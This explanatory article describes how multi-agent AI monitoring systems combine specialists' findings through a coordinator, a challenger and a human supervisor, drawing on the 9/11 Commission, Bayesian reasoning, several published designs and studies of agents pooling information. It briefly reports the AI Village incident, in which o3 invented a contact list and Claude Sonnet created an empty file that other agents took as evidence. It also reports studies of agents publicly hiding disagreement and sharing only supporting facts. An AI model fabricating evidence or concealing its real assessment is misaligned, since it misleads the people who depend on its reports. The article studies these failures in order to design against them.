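# Coordinator, challenger and human: how multi-agent monitoring systems build and test a shared picture

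## What problem are the coordinator, the challenger and the human meant to solve?

A multi-agent monitoring system is a group of AI programs that watch several streams of information at once and combine what they find into one assessment for a person. The streams might be a company's network logs, reports of illness from clinics, news about suppliers, or the activity of other AI programs. In one design, each specialist watches one stream, a coordinator combines their findings, a challenger looks for flaws in the result, and a human supervisor can pause, inspect or redirect the work.

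The programs are usually AI agents built on language models. On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it inside an ordinary program that gives it tools. The model writes a request, for instance to search a database, and the program runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it. The program can also save notes from one session to the next, which gives the agent a kind of memory.

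Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent", and the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, use a fuller definition that suits monitoring well. Their agent can plan to achieve goals, adapt as it works through a task of many steps, and interact with its environment, including by delegating to other agents, all with little or no human oversight. The limited oversight is awkward for monitoring, because somebody has to answer for what the system catches and misses.

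A monitoring system sorts through many events, most of them ordinary, to find the few that someone should act on. A simple alarm does this by comparing one number with a threshold. An agent can also read free text, look up background, and consider whether an odd event has an innocent explanation. Its output is a finding, which is one claim with its evidence, source, time and confidence.

### Too much for one reader, too little for each specialist

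The first reason to build such a system is that a person cannot read everything. *Factors Predicting Information Overload During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Digital Age* uses "information overload" to mean receiving more information in a given time than a person can process. People in that state make slower and less accurate decisions. They become too selective, ignore large amounts of material, and have trouble seeing how details relate to the whole.

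*The role of supplier-induced demand on the occurrence of information overload*, a study of reporting to managers, describes the relation between information load and decision quality as an inverted U, in which more information improves decisions up to the limit of what the reader can take in and then makes them worse. According to the review *Dealing with information overload*, overload also depends on how complex the information is and how well it fits the reader's needs. The review also reports that studies measuring how much information people felt they were receiving have produced contradictory results. A system that only reduces the amount of information may therefore help less than one that sorts it well.

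The problem grows with the number of streams, as drone operations show. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes work with emergency services and with security staff at a power plant. Having one operator per vehicle works for a few drones but breaks down as the fleet grows, because coordination takes more of the operator's effort and small uncertainties can cascade into safety problems. Alerts help only partly, because strong alerts can improve performance in the short term while narrowing the operator's attention to whatever triggered them. The same problem is routine in computer security, where alert volumes and false-alarm rates are high.

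When a company divides its monitoring streams among specialists, each one may see too little to recognize an attack. Suppose a company in Leeds has three specialists. One watches the office doors and sees an accountant's badge open the front door at 13:40. Another watches logins and sees the accountant's account sign in from Lisbon at 14:10. The third watches outgoing traffic and sees the account copy a large set of files to outside storage at 14:30. Staff travel, come to the office and make backups, so each specialist can reasonably file its event as ordinary. Together, the events suggest that somebody else is using the account, but no specialist sees all three, so the company misses the theft.

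### The 9/11 Commission's finding

The best-known real case of this kind comes from the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commissioners compared US government agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team.

Their main example was the handling of two future hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA) analysed intercepted communications associated with men named Khalid and Nawaf. Officials suspected, correctly, that the two belonged to "an operational cadre". The NSA could have found Nawaf's surname in its own database, but it saw its job as answering requests, and nobody asked. The State Department had a record showing that Hazmi had obtained a US visa in Jeddah on almost the same day as Mihdhar. The CIA followed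 the men to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, lost track of them in Bangkok, and did not tell the FBI that Mihdhar had a visa. They landed in Los Angeles unnoticed on January 15, 2000. By August 2001 the FBI was looking for them and had also arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist who was taking flying lessons. The bureau's acting director did not hear about either matter until the day of the attacks.

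The Commission listed ten such missed opportunities. It judged that putting the two men on a watchlist would probably not have prevented the attacks by itself, since neither was a pilot and al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to get into the country.

The 9/11 Commission's text supports two readings of what went wrong. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, quote its conclusion that the biggest obstacle was resistance to sharing information, which suggests that agencies needed better channels between them. But in *How to Do It?*, the chapter of recommendations, the commissioners called "information sharing" and "connecting the dots" labels for the symptoms. They thought the underlying problem was that nobody was firmly in charge of the case, with the power to draw intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign tasks and follow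 them up. The head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit recalled thinking that it was not his job to direct what should be done.

Events after the attacks favour the second reading. Officials had become afraid to withhold information, so they began to circulate almost every reported threat, however dubious, even to the President. The White House's national security staff grew by half and still spent its days sifting threats and sitting in meetings. Sharing almost everything had moved the overload from the agencies to the people at the top. The Commission also expressed sympathy for working-level officers who were "drowning in information" before the attacks, so even then the government had more information than any one person could read and nobody placed to see the pattern.

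### What a shared picture adds to a pile of reports

What was missing is usually called situation awareness, which Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, formally defined in 1995. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises it as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what is likely to happen next. In the Leeds example, perceiving is knowing about the login, the badge and the copied files. Comprehending is realising that one person cannot be in two cities within half an hour. Projecting is working out which other systems the account can reach, so that someone can close them off. Each specialist can perceive what happens in its own stream, but comprehending and projecting require more than one stream.

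Armed forces and emergency services try to give a whole team this awareness through a common operating picture. JESIP's *Common operating picture*, part of the joint doctrine of Britain's emergency services, describes this as an overview of an incident, shared among the groups in command. People build it by assessing and combining information from several sources. It has to cover what has happened and what is being done about it, what the wider implications are, and what might happen in future. These three parts closely follow Endsley's three levels. A folder of every specialist's report covers only the first part, so each reader has to work out the other two alone, and readers may reach different conclusions.

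People can look at the same display and still misunderstand what is happening. The US Defense Department officially defined a common operational picture as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command". Two officers can look at such a display and draw opposite conclusions. They can also draw the same wrong conclusion, and sharing an identical display makes this more likely if the display is wrong. *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (Nextgov, 2003) reported on a doctrine meant to improve on the identical display. Users would pull in the information they needed and combine their different views, so that everybody understood what was happening.

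In a multi-agent monitoring system, the shared picture is the current assessment that all the roles work from, together with its evidence, confidence level and open disputes. It also needs provenance, a record of where each claim came from and how it was processed. Without provenance, a coordinator that receives the same rumour through three specialists may count it as three confirmations.

### What each role may and may not do

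Real systems often merge two of the roles or leave one out. When a system has all three as separate roles, the limits on each role matter as much as its duties.

| Role | Job | May | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Watches one domain or source and reports findings | Search its own source freely; state how confident it is | Reach into other sources; decide what the whole picture means |
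| Coordinator | Combines findings into one assessment | Ask specialists to look again; merge and rank findings; pass items up | Carry out the response; drop a finding without leaving a record |
| Challenger | Attacks the assessment's assumptions and evidence | Open the evidence behind any finding; propose another explanation | Rewrite the assessment; keep it from the supervisor |
| Supervisor (human) | Receives the assessment and decides | Pause, inspect or redirect any part; approve or refuse an action | Erase findings or objections from the record |

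The specialist's limits follow the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) applies to agents. Each agent gets only the access its current task needs, so an intruder who takes over the agent that reads door badges gains access only to badge data.

The 9/11 Commission's proposal for a National Counterterrorism Center is a good human model for the coordinator. The centre would pool intelligence from every agency, request further collection, plan joint operations and track their progress. The agencies would still carry out the operations, and the President and the National Security Council would still set policy. If an agency objected to its part in a plan and could not settle the matter, the dispute would go up to the Council. In a monitoring system, passing an item to a role with more authority is called escalation. The commissioners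 conceded that the centre's ability to manage everything was both the plan's greatest virtue and its most serious danger, because it might concentrate too much power in one place. A software coordinator carries a milder version of that risk, because every finding passes through it and its mistakes reach everyone.

The drone prototype that Merritt and colleagues built has five agents. A coordinator interprets the operator's command and splits it into smaller requests, three others handle schedules, maps and drone movement, and a summarizer reports what has been done. Before any drone moves, the operator sees the proposed action and has to confirm it. This is a checkpoint, a point at which work stops until a named person decides whether it continues. None of the five agents has the job of arguing that the plan is wrong, so the operator has to do that alone.

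### Challengers, red teams and voters

The challenger is needed because a combined assessment can be coherent and confident but still wrong. Córdova and colleagues list premature consensus, in which a group settles on an early favourite before weighing the alternatives, among the common failings of groups. In their experiment, a language model monitored a group's chat and, when agreement seemed to be forming too fast, acted as devil's advocate by proposing another option. The model did not know the right answer, so it could only prompt the group to reconsider. Intelligence services gave people this role much earlier, notably in Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit.

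A challenger tests whether a particular conclusion is true. This differs from the usual work of a red team, which attacks an organisation's defences, with its permission, to see whether they can be beaten. In the Leeds example, a red team would steal an accountant's password, sign in from abroad, and see whether the monitoring system noticed. A challenger would examine the evidence for the assessment that a thief is using the account. The login might appear to come from Lisbon only because the company routes its remote connections through a server there. Some organisations use "red team" for both jobs.

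A challenger also differs from a voter. Many AI systems put the same question to several agents and take the majority answer. Five agents might read the three findings from Leeds and vote four to one for theft, but if all five trust the same faulty location data, the fourth vote adds very little to the first. A challenger has to give the group a reason, not just an opinion, and preferably a reason that somebody can check, for example by looking up who owns the Lisbon address or ringing the accountant.

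The final check is the human supervisor, and people are not naturally good at this kind of checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It tends to be most dangerous when the machine is usually right, because people come to see checking as a waste of time. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says designers have to protect human review against both automation bias and cognitive overload, and it recommends approval gates for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It also recommends that the means of stopping an agent be outside the agent's control, since a pause button that works only if the agent cooperates is of little use to the supervisor.

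## How does a finding travel from a specialist to the human?

A finding goes through seven steps. The system takes in data, and a specialist reports something odd. The coordinator matches the report with others about the same event and drafts an assessment. The challenger objects, and the coordinator replies. The human supervisor then receives the result, along with any unsettled dispute.

In an invented city, a water specialist reads chlorine sensors in the pipes, a hospital specialist reads emergency-department records, and a network specialist watches the computers that run the treatment plant. One hot morning in July, each of them sees a weak sign that the water in the eastern district may be contaminated.

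### The specialist's report

Intake is mostly ordinary software that fetches new data and works out what has changed. *EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an outbreak-warning platform that checks each official source on that source's publishing schedule. The platform compares every release with its existing records and saves the new figures and any corrections to old ones. It also stores where the data came from, when it fetched them and which period they cover. It helps to keep the fetch time separate from the period covered, because a table downloaded this morning may describe last month's patients.

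The specialist then puts what it has found on a form. In the city, the three forms look like this:

| | Water | Hospital | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Chlorine is low in the eastern district | Vomiting cases are up in the eastern district | An unfamiliar machine logged in to the chlorine pump controller |
| Evidence | 0.2 mg per litre; the usual level is 0.5 | 31 patients; the usual number is 20 | One login, lasting four minutes |
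| Source | Two pipe sensors | Emergency-department register | Plant access log |
| Time | 06:00 to 09:00 today | The 24 hours to 09:00 today | 02:14 today |
| Confidence in the claim | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| What would disprove it | A hand test showing normal chlorine | A recount showing that clerks entered patients twice | A fault in the log |

The water specialist's 95% confidence applies to the observation that the chlorine is low, not to the conclusion that the water is contaminated. A coordinator that confused the two would get a very wrong answer. *BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026), a design for agents that help managers make decisions, guards against this by requiring every probability to come with the event it refers to, the period it covers and the method that produced it.

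A program can detect missing information more easily in a form than in a paragraph of prose. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of an office assistant that sends a booking agent a travel request in prose and leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. On a form, the empty field would have stopped the booking until somebody asked for the airport. The report also cites a study that traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to poor coordination between the agents.

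A complete form can still be false. In 2025 four agents in a public experiment called AI Village were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days while people kept telling them that it did not exist. Reid and colleagues think that provenance, a note of who made the file and on what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real list. Manivannan's stricter design requires each piece of evidence to have a pointer to its source, a retrieval time and a digital fingerprint of its content, and agents cannot turn a claim into evidence by repeating it.

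### Matching and the first draft

The coordinator now has to decide which findings concern the same event. One method is to compare the claims they contain. In *Beyond Final Outcomes*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) use a language model to split agents' statements into single claims and score each pair of claims from 0 to 1 for how closely they correspond. Pairs that score below 0.75 don't count as matches. They built this to study how information spreads through groups of agents discussing the news. Their overall measure, which combines shared claims with shared opinions, had correlations of 0.64 to 0.99 with human ratings on three small datasets.

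This method could catch a single rumour that arrives by three routes. It would not connect the city's three findings, because low chlorine, vomiting and a strange login are different claims. To connect them, the coordinator has to match them by place and time and recognise that one cause could produce all three. Jiang and colleagues also point out that two groups of agents can reach the same verdict while holding quite different information. The coordinator should therefore collect each specialist's claims, not just its verdict on whether the water is safe.

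Next, the coordinator has to combine three weak signs into one estimate. Suppose the district's water is contaminated on one day in 1,000. This is the prior, the probability before anyone looks at today's evidence. Suppose also that each sign appears on 50% of contaminated days and 10% of clean ones. Each sign is then five times as likely on a contaminated day as on a clean one, so its likelihood ratio is five.

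Over 100,000 days, the water would be contaminated on 100, and chlorine would be low on 50 of those. Chlorine would also be low on 9,990 of the 99,900 clean days. So of the 10,040 days with low chlorine, the water is contaminated on only 50, or about 0.5%. Contamination is about five times as likely on these days as on an average day, but it is so rare that the water is still almost certainly fine.

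Odds are easier to work with when there are several signs. The prior odds are 1 to 999, and each independent sign multiplies them by five. The probability is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of the two.

| Independent signs | Odds of contamination | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One | 5 to 999 | 0.5% |
| Two | 25 to 999 | 2.4% |
| Three | 125 to 999 | 11.1% |

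The coordinator's draft puts the chance of contamination at 11% and recommends telling residents to boil their water. Before the draft enters the shared picture, a program can check that it has every required part. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) includes this step in its general blueprint for such systems. The draft would pass because nothing is missing and the multiplication is correct.

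### The objection and the reply

The challenger checks the weather and finds that the city is in its third day of a heat wave. Chlorine breaks down faster in warm water. Hot weather also sends people to hospital with heat exhaustion, which can cause vomiting. The heat could therefore have caused both the drop in chlorine and the vomiting cases without any contamination.

This matters because the coordinator multiplied the signs as if they were independent. If these two were, each appearing on 10% of clean days, they would appear together on only 1% of clean days, and the pair would be fairly strong evidence. But if heat tends to cause both, they could appear together on nearly 10% of clean days, and the second sign would add little to the first. The challenger proposes counting the two as one. With the login, that leaves two independent signs, and the probability falls from 11% to 2.4%.

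Counting the pair as one sign is a rule of thumb that may be too generous. If a heat wave this strong would cause low chlorine and vomiting on almost any day, the pair is hardly evidence. That leaves only the login, and the figure drops to 0.5%. If the heat explains only part of the change, the right figure is between 2.4% and 11%. City records of earlier heat waves would help settle this, so a good objection would include a request to the specialists for them.

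The challenger has argued that the evidence supports contamination less strongly than the draft claimed, not that the water is clean. Manivannan's record distinguishes objections that "rebut" a claim by supporting the opposite conclusion from those that "undercut" it by attacking the reasoning behind it. The record also lists the separate lines of support for each claim. A claim that loses only some of them becomes weaker, and one that loses all of them goes out of date and needs fresh work. In the city, the heat wave makes two of the signs weaker evidence, but the login still counts, so the assessment survives in a weaker form.

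The coordinator must then reply to every objection. In Manivannan's design, each objection gets a label: open, answered, accepted as a remaining doubt, rejected with a stated reason, or deferred by the human. Agents cannot dismiss an objection by vote, and only the human may defer a question that depends on values, such as how much disruption from a false alarm is acceptable. In the city, the coordinator accepts the point about the heat wave and changes its estimate. The challenger has also suggested that the login belonged to a contractor working at night. The coordinator cannot tell whether it did, so that objection stays open.

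### What the supervisor should see

The supervisor should first see the 2.4%, expressed as about a 1 in 40 chance that the water is contaminated, which is 24 times the usual risk. A label such as "low risk" would hide that increase. The supervisor should also see the earlier 11%, with a sentence on why it changed, because a supervisor who doubts the heat wave explanation needs to know how much the estimate depends on it. The three findings should follow, with their sources and times, and then the open question about the login.

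The supervisor also needs to know which checks could reduce the doubt and how long they take. Calling the plant's contractors takes minutes. A technician can test the chlorine by hand within the hour, but this would only confirm the reading, since heat also lowers real chlorine levels. A laboratory culture for bacteria takes about a day and is a much better test of whether the water is safe to drink. A sensible recommendation would be to make the calls and take the samples now, and to reconsider the boil-water notice at once if no contractor recognises the login.

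Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, built a system of four agents, including a Challenger and an Integrator, that ends every session with a packet much like this. The packet contains the chosen option and the reasons for it, unresolved objections, a minority report, the next actions and the conditions for reopening the decision. On 45 test tasks, the system produced a full packet every time and a minority report 98% of the time. A single agent produced a full packet 1% of the time and never wrote a minority report.

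The packets did not improve the content, however. Another language model scored the answers without knowing which system had written them, and gave the single agent 8.84 out of 10 and the four-agent system 8.24. The single agent also named more risks per task (10.5 against 4.3) and more objections (7.3 against 3.8). The four agents scored higher only on five tasks that required combining partial information, by 9.56 to 9.25. So a supervisor will always find some objections in a section headed "objections", but they may not be the important ones.

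A packet can also leave out too much. Manivannan tested the BoardroomAI design on 12 invented business cases in which a human changed something partway through, such as cutting the budget. The system reworked only the affected parts of the assessment and passed them on to be combined into a new decision. It reached a valid decision in six cases and declined to decide in the other six, because the material passed on left out some of the limits and criteria the decision had to meet. Declining was better than guessing, but a human who gets an equally trimmed summary may not notice what is missing. The packet should therefore also state the fixed limits, such as how long the laboratory takes.

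### Reviewing everything, or only what looks serious

The challenger's work takes time and money, and designers can arrange it in several ways. The city's system produces 1,000 drafts a day. Suppose three reviewers check each one. The first checks the sources in 4 minutes, the second looks for other explanations in 10, and the third checks the arithmetic in 2.

| Arrangement | Delay for a reviewed draft | Reviewing time per day |
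|---|---|---|
| One after another | 16 minutes | 16,000 minutes |
| All at once | 10 minutes, plus time to merge the comments | 16,000 minutes, plus merging |
| One after another, for the top 5% only | 16 minutes for 50 drafts, none for the other 950 | 800 minutes |

Parallel review is faster but takes no less work, and it can miss errors when one check depends on another. In the water case, a reviewer who checked the arithmetic at the same time as the others would approve the 11%, because the multiplication looks wrong only after someone has raised the heat wave. Independent checks, such as whether the sensors work and whether the hospital count is right, can safely run in parallel.

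Reviewing only findings above a threshold saves the most, and the savings can be large. Prakash's system used about 62 times as many tokens (the small chunks of text by which companies price language models) as a single agent, yet it scored lower on routine tasks (5.39 against 7.88). This is a good reason not to debate every finding in full.

The threshold has to come after the coordinator matches findings. In the water case, each of the three signs alone implies a 0.5% chance of contamination. If the system dropped every finding below 1%, it would drop all three before the coordinator could match them, and nobody would see the 11% chance they imply together. Even after matching, the threshold only sends the challenger drafts that may exaggerate a danger, so the challenger doesn't check those that wrongly dismiss one. Reviewing a small random sample of the low-scoring drafts would at least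 show how often they wrongly dismiss a danger.

Some systems send a human the doubtful cases instead of the most serious ones. *EpiQAL* (2026), a set of test questions about epidemiology, used a group of language models to check each proposed answer option. In its example with nine votes, an option with six or more votes to keep it was accepted automatically, one with exactly five went to a person, and one with fewer than five was rejected. This takes little human time, but if the models all make the same mistake, they will vote unanimously and no person will review the option.

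### Three real designs

EpiGuard and ARIES both watch for disease outbreaks. Wattamwar and Akwafuo (2026) modelled ARIES on the chain of command in a public health emergency centre. The United Nations University (UNU) built Vanguard-MAS to check companies that sell it software and online services, and it is the only one of the three systems with a challenger.

| | Vanguard-MAS | EpiGuard | ARIES |
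|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Investigators that research different risk areas | Components for data, analysis and reports, not for separate domains | One each for medical papers, US health statistics and World Health Organization (WHO) alerts |
| Coordinator | An orchestrator | A planning centre that runs on a language model | A manager agent |
| Challenger | A Devil's Advocate agent | None | None |
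| Human | Answers questions at the start and reviews the report | Requests and receives reports | Asks the question and can check the sources |
| Starts work | On request | Collects data on a schedule | On request |

UNU's *Vanguard-MAS* describes a system for applying the university's policy on supplier risk without sending every company the same long questionnaire. Investigators search the web on several topics at once, and later stages check the findings, compare them with the university's requirements, challenge them and write a recommendation. Each finding has a claim, a quotation from the source and a confidence score between 0 and 1, but no field for what would disprove the claim.

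Fixed rules then adjust the confidence. A finding from the supplier's own website gains 0.2, one from a security news site gains 0.1, and one about a company with a similar name loses 0.5. The penalty addresses the real problem of matching findings to the wrong company. Giving the largest bonus to the supplier's own website is more debatable, because the supplier has the most to gain from a good report.

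The Devil's Advocate makes up for some of this. If an investigator finds that a company has passed a security audit, the Devil's Advocate searches for breaches at that company. If the finding is about finances, it searches for layoffs and debt. To prevent fabricated objections, the system discards any that mention a lawsuit or a breach missing from the search result behind them. In the system's most structured mode, three serious objections lower the rating of the supplier's safeguards by one level, and six lower it by two.

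Counting objections like this can repeat the coordinator's mistake in the water case. UNU removes duplicates by comparing web addresses and court case numbers, so it can recognise one lawsuit that appears in two places. But three news stories about a single breach have three addresses, so they could count as three objections. The pipeline also has no step for the coordinator to reply. The objections go into the score and into their own section of the report, and the human reader must decide whether they were fair.

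UNU's reports show which steps the system skipped or could not complete. If a user switches off the Devil's Advocate to save time, the report states that this phase was skipped, so that readers don't assume it found no risks. If every web search fails, the report opens with a warning. In one sample report, eight model calls cost about 17 cents. UNU describes human review as indispensable, and its documentation reports no test of how often the recommendations are right. Continuous monitoring is still only planned, so the system assesses a supplier only on request and would not detect a breach the following week.

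EpiGuard is closer to true monitoring. It follows official sources from several countries and covers more than 50 diseases. When it has a long enough record for a disease, it tries more than 30 forecasting methods on the most recent weeks, picks the one with the smallest error and uses it to predict the weeks ahead. When there is little or no record, a language model judges the risk from published reports. A validator then checks that EpiGuard's own report is complete and free of problems such as numerical forecasts without supporting data. Wei and colleagues describe no step at which anyone argues against a warning or approves it.

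It would help to have a challenger test the warning levels too. EpiGuard rates a disease CRITICAL if the latest figure is in the top tenth of its past figures, or if the forecast is higher than any of them. By definition, about one ordinary week in ten will meet the first condition. For 50 diseases with long records, that means about five CRITICAL ratings in an average week when nothing unusual is happening.

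Wei and colleagues measured how accurately EpiGuard predicted the next four weeks of ten US diseases and five Chinese series of test results. Its average error was about 14% lower than that of the best competing system on the US data and 10% lower on the Chinese data. But on the Chinese data a single forecasting model, Toto 2.0, did slightly better alone than EpiGuard did by choosing among many. On the US data, EpiGuard and the best single model, Moirai 2.0, each had the lower error on one of the two measures. Choosing automatically is still useful, since nobody knows in advance which model will suit a new disease. The study did not measure false alarms or missed outbreaks. As evidence of early warning, it offers one outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, in which the forecast rose before the official notice, but one success cannot show how often the forecast rises and no outbreak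 follows.

The ARIES manager splits a question into parts, sends them to its three specialists at the same time and looks for contradictions in their answers, such as a "low risk" notice from the WHO alongside a jump in US deaths. This check is useful, but only when the sources disagree. In the water case, all three specialists agreed, and the problem was that two of them were detecting the effects of the same weather.

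Wattamwar and Akwafuo tested ARIES by asking it one question about mpox with four combinations of language models and counting the words and sources in each answer. The shortest answer had 323 words and 3 sources, and the longest had 2,962 words and 20 sources. They preferred the longest, but they did not check whether any of the answers were correct or compare them with an epidemiologist's. They concluded that the system cross-checks sources better than people can, which this test cannot show. In the run that used GPT-4o for every agent, the source list had placeholder text where the links should have been. The system's logs recorded which pages the agents had visited, but the person reading the answer could not see the logs.

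## Why do important facts held by one specialist fail to reach the shared picture?

In the water example, every specialist recorded what it had seen on a form, so the coordinator had all three signs to work with. When groups discuss a problem freely, their members often repeat what everybody already knows and agree on an answer without hearing the one fact that would have changed it.

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the standard test of this problem in 1985. A group must choose between several options. All its members receive a set of shared facts, which favour a wrong option. Each member also receives facts that nobody else has, and the group can find the right answer only by combining them. This arrangement is called a hidden profile. The members do not know which of their facts are private, so none of them realises that the others are missing something.

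Groups of people are bad at pooling facts that only one member knows. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod covered 25 years of experiments on this problem. According to the summary by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, groups discussed shared facts far more than private ones, and they found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had every fact. Chance explains part of this, because more people can bring up a shared fact. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know will come up in 76% of discussions, and a fact that only one knows will come up in 30%.

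### The same test for AI agents

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for groups of language models. They wrote three tasks by hand and adapted five from studies with people. GPT-4.1 wrote another 200, of which they kept 57. To qualify, a task had to be one that a GPT-4.1 agent answered correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts, but at most 20% of the time with only its own share.

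In one of the handwritten tasks, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate after heavy rain. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. Based on these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

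Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water, so the bridge will soon be unsafe. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck, so the tunnel is ruled out too. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway. None of the four private facts looks decisive alone, and the river being below the bridge even sounds like good news.

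Li and colleagues gave the three handwritten tasks to 24 groups of four people and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents. When the facts were divided among group members, people were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts.

The full benchmark was run on 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. When each agent held only some of the facts, groups were right 30.1% of the time on average after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%, still 31 points below its own score with all the facts. The gap was 75 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. How well a model reasoned on its own did not reliably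 predict how well it did in a group.

### Finding the fault

The agents might need more time or better instructions, or they might be unable to combine the facts even when they receive them. Li and colleagues tested these possible explanations for the gap, mostly with GPT-4.1 on three tasks.

Accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds of discussion to 23.3% after fifteen, then fell to 13.3% after twenty. Asking the agents to cooperate left accuracy at 20% to 24%, while asking them to share all their information raised it to 46.7%.

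Larger groups seemed to gain less from discussion. It raised accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three, 25 points in groups of four and 0.6 points in groups of seven. The decline may be less steady than it looks from these figures, because the larger groups had different tasks, only five for each size, and groups of six gained more than groups of five. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that discussion among a dozen specialists would work well.

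The most informative tests used 18 tasks. In one test, every agent's first message automatically included everything it knew. In another, a "secretary" agent summarised the discussion after each round. A third test used a short procedure called Exchange-then-Decide. The table shows how often agents were right.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
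| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% | Not tested |
| Exchange-then-Decide | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% | Not tested |

Forced disclosure almost closes the gap, so these models can combine the facts once they have them, but they fail to share them on their own. A secretary can't fix that, because a summary contains only what somebody has already said. The secretary still helped the Gemini agents a lot, perhaps because they mentioned more facts and the summary stopped the group from overlooking them, but it did little for GPT-4.1. A coordinator that only merges the reports it receives has the same limit, and has to ask for what is missing to do better.

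Exchange-then-Decide is a simple way of asking agents for the facts they hold. In each of two exchange rounds, every agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes, all in a single pass. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

The good results are partly due to the small size of the tasks. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) reports that HiddenBench contains 250 shared facts and 253 private ones. An agent therefore holds about four shared facts and one private fact, and it can state two to four of the five in the two exchange rounds. A specialist that reads network logs may hold thousands of entries, so asking it for "one or two relevant facts" would be much less likely to bring out the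 right one.

### Why agents keep facts back

Without such a procedure, agents may state hardly any of their private facts. Imel and colleagues ran ordinary HiddenBench discussions with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and searched the messages for each private fact. They found only 1.7% of the facts stated in full, though the search missed paraphrases, so the true figure is probably higher. The model also answered less accurately after reading a whole transcript (25.6% correct) than with no notes at all (35.9%). With every fact, it was right 89.7% of the time.

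One likely reason is pressure to agree. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a mathematical model of a group whose majority starts out wrong. It uses three rates:

- *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority goes along with it in public.
- *a* is how often an agent that goes along in public also adopts the majority's answer in private.
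- *γ* is how much more often agents who meet disagreement switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

A small minority with the right answer can grow only if *c* is below a critical value, *c\** = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*). If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the critical value is about 0.55, so the group can recover as long as agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If *a* rises to 0.9, the critical value drops to 0.4, and the group needs more open disagreement to recover because each agent that gives way in public is more likely to abandon the right answer permanently.

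Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models by comparing what each agent told the group with what it answered when asked separately and promised that nobody would see the reply. As the model predicts, groups gained less from discussion the further *c* rose above the critical value. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced the hiding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it.

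Models that reason before answering hid their disagreement less often, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily. They also shared only the facts that supported their own answer. Switching the reasoning off made discussion more useful. When the experimenters forced agents to state their private answers, only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, improved much. Getting agents to speak up is therefore not enough if they share facts selectively.

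A monitoring system can avoid some of this pressure by collecting every specialist's findings before sharing them with the others. It can also ask for evidence before opinions, but this doesn't reliably help. When Imel and colleagues told agents to state their evidence before recommending anything, decisions made from the transcript improved by 31 points with Llama-3.1-8B but did not detectably change with Qwen2.5-7B.

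### Facts travel better than verdicts

The coordinator also has to ask for the right kind of information. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse sent. If each reports only the probability that the order is correct, both will say 50%, whatever they have seen. Both reports are accurate, but the coordinator learns nothing from them. If each names the connector instead, the coordinator can tell whether the two match. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) uses this example to separate three ways of losing a fact: the report's format may not allow for it, the sender may not choose to send it, or the receiver may not use it properly.

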